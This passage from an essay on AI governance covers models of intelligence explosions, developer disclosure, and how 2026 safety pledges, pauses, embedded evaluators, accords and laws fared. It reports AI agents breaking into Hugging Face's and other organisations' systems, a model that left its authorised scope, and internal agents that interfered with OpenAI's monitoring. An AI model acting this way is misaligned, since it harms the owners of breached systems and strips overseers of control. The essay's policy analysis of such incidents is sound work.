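Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding staff and computing power. In the version of their model that they compare with data, this happens if three numbers multiply to more than 1:

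1. The return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort.
2. How strongly research effort, including the AI's own contribution, responds to more capable AI.
3. How strongly AI capability responds to more efficient algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI. The product passes 1 if each extra point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Based on how much engineers say AI helps them, they estimate that the gain has been about 9% per point since the launch of coding agents. The loop therefore has about 60% of the strength it needs to reach that threshold, though it seems to be getting stronger. The estimates of *r* above 1 given earlier are consistent with this because they describe a future in which AI does all the research.

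A loop can matter a great deal without reaching the threshold. At 60%, each improvement leads to another 60% as large, then one 36% as large, and so on, for a total of 2.5 times the original. In a simple version of the model, a loop that stayed at that strength would eventually make progress 2.5 times as fast as it would be without the loop, provided that companies kept adding staff and computing power at the same rate.

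The 9% estimate and the threshold are both rough. For example, published estimates of how quickly AI training as a whole becomes more efficient range from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year. On the model's logarithmic scale, the higher estimate is nearly twice the lower one. That much uncertainty in one input could be enough to close the gap between 9% and 15%.

The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become extremely good at improving its own algorithms without becoming much better at anything else, since computers can easily check whether a program runs faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that the loop needs only those narrow abilities. This is probably the most worrying possibility in their paper for anyone who hopes to leave strategy to later AI, because an intelligence explosion could begin, and bring new dangers such as better hacking, while AI still gave poor strategic advice.

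Progress might also come in spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI makes one of them 100 times more efficient. The total computing power needed falls only from 100 units to 50.5, and further improvements to that process could save at most another 0.5 units. Progress would then slow down until AI could improve the other process too.

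In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord examines what he calls the generation time, the time one cycle of the feedback loop takes. Most models of intelligence explosions leave it out. A new set of instructions for an AI agent might take seconds to design, a better training method takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines might take decades.

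Ord illustrates the importance of generation time, the time each round of improvement takes, with an old example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose AI does all the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI now thinks twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year and the one after that six months. The times add up to four years, by which point there would have been infinitely many doublings. Ord shows that growth of this kind is possible only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. A fixed minimum time per round rules it out, however large each improvement is.

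A minimum doubling time seems very likely, because factories and training runs take time, but growth could still become extremely fast. If no doubling could take less than three months, Solomonoff's computers would reach that limit within four years and then become 16 times faster every year, compared with about 1.4 times at the start. Ord thinks an explosion, if one happened, could plausibly follow a similar course: growth at human speed, then acceleration, then steady growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

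Ord also cautions that measurements like the 9% and the 15% can't confirm or rule out that growth is heading for infinity, because they cover a limited period and the answer depends on the whole future course of the loop. A gain above 15% would be evidence of an explosion and a gain below it evidence against one, but he considers both kinds of evidence limited. He wants policymakers to consider making companies report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training.

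In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview from July 2026, Ord says that AI research by AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion and that AGI could easily be more than a decade away. He describes today's feedback loop as gradual, with AI taking over coding and simple experiments first, and says it may later do more of the research. But he finds an explosion credible, and even without one, a constant tenfold speed-up would be dangerous because it would fit a decade of progress into each year. He therefore recommends a mixture of work that would be useful whether AGI arrives next year or after 2040. This advice is hard to reconcile with postponing every question about later stages, since an early arrival might leave no time to return to them.

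### What developers could publish

AI companies have the best data on the loop, but their published figures are hard to interpret. Anthropic reports that AI completes 26% of its research and development with only high-level supervision, which is not a measure of speed. If AI did that share instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the work would go about 1.35 times as fast. If the share were 90%, it would go ten times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because AI also makes it worth running experiments that nobody would have had time for, or smaller, because people have to check the results.

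Claims about individual projects are even harder to use. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page system card doesn't mention this contribution. Without knowing how long the rest of the project took, outsiders can't tell how much faster the company is working.

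Cunningham and colleagues list figures that companies could feasibly share. These include how fast their algorithms are improving, how they divide research spending among staff, data, experiments and running AI models, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. No public data currently exists on how much companies spend on running models for research. Genewein and colleagues also want researchers to track indicators of automation. They call this a relatively modest measure that might have disproportionate benefits.

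Those figures would be most useful alongside repeated shadow evaluations, because together they would show whether AI's judgement was keeping up with its speed. If the gain per index point passed 15% while experts were still rejecting what AI wrote about open-ended questions, people would have to make many of the hardest decisions with whatever research they had already done. If agents began to produce good strategic research while the loop was still weak, and outsiders could use those agents, most of the questions in the middle column of the essay's table could safely wait.

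## Whether preparations made now hold when tested

Pledges and laws made now are useful only if they are still in force when someone wants to break them. Before 2026 there was very little evidence on whether they would last, because hardly any of the measures proposed for advanced AI had been tested in an emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Over the next five months, other breaches came to light, companies paused some of their work, six of them signed an accord at the White House, and American voters elected a new Congress.

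### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company intends to have before it builds or releases more capable models. The policy used to include a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate, but version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped it. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor (*Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, 2026).

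Anthropic had therefore dropped the pledge almost five months before the Hugging Face attack, so nobody can know whether the company would have kept it. The new exception applies when the pledge would have mattered most. A company with a comfortable lead loses little by pausing and might do so without a promise, but one with rivals close behind has more reason to cut corners. Still, a pause by one company may achieve little if less careful rivals carry on, so Anthropic's original promise to pause alone was probably badly designed.

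The new policy relies more on published Risk Reports, which outsiders can check. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research, and in May METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to reflect changes described in the review. Publishing and correcting reports is a much weaker commitment than pausing, but a company can keep it without falling behind competitors.

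### Pauses after the breaches

In August both Anthropic and OpenAI stopped some of their work. Anthropic had found that its models had also got into outside organisations' systems during badly configured tests. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), it halted external evaluations of hacking ability and, for several weeks, paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trying things and receiving a score. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning that prepares its models for release, and a hold until 28 August on its largest planned training run.

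After another incident on 20 September, OpenAI paused all other training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* (2026). Within days it had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within the scope OpenAI had authorised during internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

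Anthropic paused some training even though it no longer had a pledge to do so, which suggests that a company under public scrutiny doesn't always need a pledge to pause. But these pauses were mostly short, and the companies decided for themselves what to stop and when to start again. OpenAI's threshold for dangerous hacking ability, written in advance, had some effect. When the earlier model, Astra, became the first to cross it, OpenAI restricted the full hacking abilities to a small group of testers but still released the rest of the model.

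Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint, because OpenAI gave up a planned product based on its own tests. However, a company can still use an unreleased model internally, and much of the danger comes from that use. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because it arose much earlier in development. The problem continued after the September pause. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to interfere with its monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

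### The employees' letter and Amodei's proposal

The July letter from employees of frontier companies was called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed embedding outside evaluators in AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. Anthropic committed unilaterally to the first of these steps. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

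The similar titles suggest that the letter had some influence on the essay, but between the two came news of the breaches and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives, as CBS News' *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says* reports. 80,000 Hours credits the Hugging Face attack and Coxon's resignation with doing more than anything else to build support in Congress for action. If that's right, his resignation may have influenced politicians more than the letter did, even with its 1,300 signatories, though the letter may have made it easier for company leaders to agree with one another.

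Coordination on pace has made much less progress than the plan for evaluators. In November Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned that people could lose control of superintelligence and wrote that the industry would probably have to depart from its default path. In a reply quoted by Common Dreams, the statistician Will Fithian pointed out that Wang never said Meta would slow down. Each company seems willing to support a slowdown in general while waiting for another to go first.

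### Evaluators inside the companies

The promise about evaluators is the easiest of these commitments to check, because it only requires confirming that the evaluators are on site. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company computers, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or certain details of how the models are built.

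METR can publish its conclusions without Anthropic's approval. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic may insist on redactions in narrow, predefined categories, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. METR is so far the only evaluator with these terms. Evaluators in the middle tier get less information but can also publish freely. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, carry out narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

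Earlier preparation seems to have helped here. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a small trial at OpenAI in July and August, in which METR and Redwood Research had limited rights to publish. The trial found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that OpenAI later said it had fixed. So when company leaders suddenly wanted evaluators, METR already had people who had done similar work. Anthropic announced the evaluators' access less than five weeks after Amodei's essay.

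OpenAI followed on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors, whose jobs ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out:

- Apollo Research will look for signs that models could covertly work against their developers, and ask whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice.
- METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and separately assess the company's monitoring.
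- Transluce will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for gaps.
- Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers.

Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of assessors but concludes that its agreements with them fall short of what Altman promised. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, depending on the task, rather than an employee's general access. The terms are also short. Apollo Research's pilot runs for four months with six people (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026), and Transluce's runs for six weeks (*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*).

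Apollo's rules on publication show how much detail such an agreement needs. Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing, though not what. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask for redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable.

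Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Unlike a bank, Anthropic can ask its examiners to leave, because METR is there by invitation and no public law would stop Anthropic from withdrawing it after an embarrassing report. The prospect of bad publicity offers some protection, but probably less when the stakes are highest.

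### The White House accord and binding law

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is a single page of voluntary commitments, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) summarises the four layers of control the companies agreed to. Internal controls track how models behave in training and use, an internal team checks those controls, outside auditors check them again, and an independent committee of the board reviews the results and ensures that any problems are fixed. No one outside a company has formal power to enforce its commitments.

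The accord had no dates at first. Officials and the companies agreed on some when they met again on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The companies are to hire an external auditor by the end of December, have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, and aim to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. Outsiders can start with the simple test of whether the companies meet these dates, but a harder test will come when an auditor objects to something a company badly wants to do.

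The accord, a weak public agreement, may already have given OpenAI a respectable way to back out of a stronger promise. OpenAI presented its agreements with the four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that the announcement didn't mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September, and he fears that OpenAI is retreating from it. OpenAI could still prove him wrong by extending the access after the pilot.

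A company can't withdraw from a state law such as Illinois's SB 315. The law stays in force unless the legislature repeals it, a court strikes it down or the federal government overrides it. A federal override is a real possibility, since Trump has signed executive orders to limit state regulation of AI, according to the Washington State broadcaster TVW.

The European Union has stronger powers. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require a developer to restrict or withdraw one, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers began about three weeks after the Hugging Face attack, so that attack didn't test them. But legislators can postpone binding rules before they take effect, as the EU did with another part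 of the Act. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Some of them had been due to apply from August 2026, and the change took effect six days before they would have.

New definitions can also change what American laws cover. Trump has ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order alters no statute but requires officials to draft a new legal definition for Congress. If Congress adopted a narrower definition, existing laws could stop covering some technologies without being repealed.

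The most aggressive public response to the attack used laws that are not specific to AI. On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He calls the attack one of 80 known incidents, and wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up profits from those he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

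California wrote both laws long before anyone built such agents, but they could still be used because they are general. However, lawsuits under them start after the damage is done and can take years. The case also matters for voluntary promises, because Bonta alleges that OpenAI's safety assurances were deceptive. If the court agrees, breaking a published safety promise could become expensive. Arnold & Porter add that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed them. The danger is that company lawyers will respond by making the promises vaguer.

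### What the US–China dialogue has changed

Plans for an international slowdown depend on the United States and China, which until recently had no regular channel for discussing advanced AI. In September they agreed to create one. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet by November. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave before travelling to Shenzhen: avoiding misunderstandings, sharing good practice in testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control, and setting up a direct line for warnings about serious incidents.

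After the presidents met, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The reported agreement is broader than the one from November 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons, but it is much less definite, because even an officer who approves a hundred machine recommendations an hour is "involved" in each of them. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions stay with people, commanders under pressure could come to rely on the machines.

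So far the talks have placed no limit on what either country may build, and Trump has said he opposes any international regulation of the technology. The incident line could still be valuable, because after an attack by rogue agents each government would need to know quickly whether the other was behind it. The line would also be much easier to maintain than a treaty, because neither side gives anything up by answering.

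### What the new Congress could do

80,000 Hours reports that the November elections will give Democrats at least 250 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats. It ranks AI as perhaps the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing toward them. It also cites polling in which 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly, while four in five wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development.

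A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. If every Democrat supported it, only four Republicans would need to join them, and several Republican senators, including Josh Hawley, have already pushed for action. Overriding a presidential veto is much harder. It takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so eleven Senate Republicans (a quarter of the party's senators) and about 40 House Republicans (more than a fifth of its representatives) would have to vote against their own president.

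80,000 Hours therefore looks for ways around the veto. Congress could pass measures with very wide support, perhaps including a requirement to protect model weights from theft and protection for whistleblowers. It could expand CAISI through the annual defence bill, which is hard for the president to veto. Senators could block unsuitable nominees. Committees could also hold hearings and question company staff under oath, for instance about unpublished safety tests. Hearings may be the most useful option in the short run, since they don't need the president's signature and would provide facts for later laws.

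These workarounds probably won't produce a slowdown. 80,000 Hours guesses that a slowdown would take another shock at least as great as the Hugging Face attack, and that politicians' willingness to act could then be 10 or 100 times greater than now. It wants people to draft good legislation before such a shock. It expects that the legislators involved will then know less about AI than those who work on it today, that the public will want companies punished, and that advocates will need one simple message, which it guesses will be "ban superintelligence".

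In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. According to Common Dreams, it would prohibit superintelligent systems, pause advanced AI development until there were federal safety rules, and create a Cabinet-level agency. Its drafters will need to define superintelligence carefully, because the executive branch now uses "super intelligence" to mean what "artificial intelligence" normally means in law. A hurried ban that borrowed the government's term could cover ordinary software such as spam filters.

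The events of 2026 partly support the advice to prepare. Bills with binding requirements were ready by the time public attention peaked, but the president signed a one-page voluntary document. Having a text ready saves time only if the people who can adopt it want to, or can no longer refuse.

### Who can end a measure and who checks it

| Measure | Who can end it | Who checks it | Ready before the July attack? |
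|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pledge to pause | Anthropic | Mainly Anthropic | No, Anthropic had dropped it |
| Pauses in training | The company | Mainly the company | No |
| METR's team at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's readers | Partly, through earlier pilots |
| White House accord | Any signatory, for itself | Auditors whom the companies hire | No |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | EU legislators | The Commission and the courts | Law passed, powers not yet in force |
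| California's lawsuit | The attorney general or the court | The court | Yes, under much older laws |
| US–China understanding on military AI | Either government | Nobody | No |

In the upper half of the table, most measures restrain a company that can end them by itself. Suppose the company has a 30% chance each year of wanting to drop a commitment. If it can do so alone, the commitment has a 34% chance of lasting three years. If an independent body must agree in the same year, and also has a 30% chance each year of wanting to drop the commitment, that rises to 75%. Their decisions may be correlated, since the same competitive pressure or election can change both their minds, but a second party still helps unless it always agrees with the company.

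When checking on a developer, the Commission can force it to hand over documents, whereas METR sees only what Anthropic lets it see. But six people working inside a company may notice things that an official wouldn't know to ask for. The best arrangement would probably give evaluators like METR's a legal right to be there.

All this rests on a handful of cases from one year, mostly reactions to the same few incidents. Nearly all the surviving measures are less than six months old. In the example above, a commitment that will probably be gone within three years has a 91% chance of lasting its first three months, and one with a 5% yearly chance of failure has a 99% chance, so early survival hardly distinguishes them. Anthropic's dropped pledge is more informative, but it is a single pledge by one company.

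### When early work makes things worse

Some preparations might do harm because they work as intended for a while, or because they last. They might, for example, speed up a race to build superintelligence. People who want a government to prepare for superintelligence have to explain how powerful it could be, and the government may then decide that it must build it first. After months of warnings, the Trump administration created a Super Intelligence Force, whose stated purpose, as Crowell & Moring quote it, includes ensuring that America continues to lead the world in the technology. But the administration already wanted to beat China, so the warnings may have mostly changed how it described its aims.

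An announced limit can also make companies hurry. If a cap on training runs takes effect in twelve months, a company that had planned a very large run for month fifteen has a reason to finish it before the cap starts. Drafters can reduce this incentive by applying the rule to the use of any powerful model, regardless of when it was trained.

Another worry is that a bad early rule will stay in place. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has opened an investigation into leading AI companies but also warns that companies could use safety concerns to lobby for rules that protect them from competitors. TVW reports similar fears among sceptics of AI catastrophe, including Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who thinks centralised control of AI is the biggest danger. If embedded evaluators cost every developer $10 million a year, that would be 0.02% of revenue for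 a company earning $50 billion and 20% for one earning $50 million. This is a good reason to exempt small developers, but not the companies whose agents have already broken into other people's systems.

Suppose a proposed rule would lower the chance of catastrophe by two percentage points if it worked and raise it by five if it backfired. It would be worth adopting only if the chance of backfire were below about 29%. Nobody can estimate that chance precisely, but if no rule is ready, a scare could prompt the crude response that IFP fears.

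Requiring a second party's consent to change a rule stops a company from dropping a good rule on its own, but it also makes a mistaken rule harder to correct. The reauthorisation clause that MacAskill recommends partly solves this problem, as long as someone other than the restrained company decides whether to renew the rule. For instance, a law could give evaluators a right of entry for three years. Companies could not remove the evaluators during that time, and legislators would have to review their findings before voting to renew the law.
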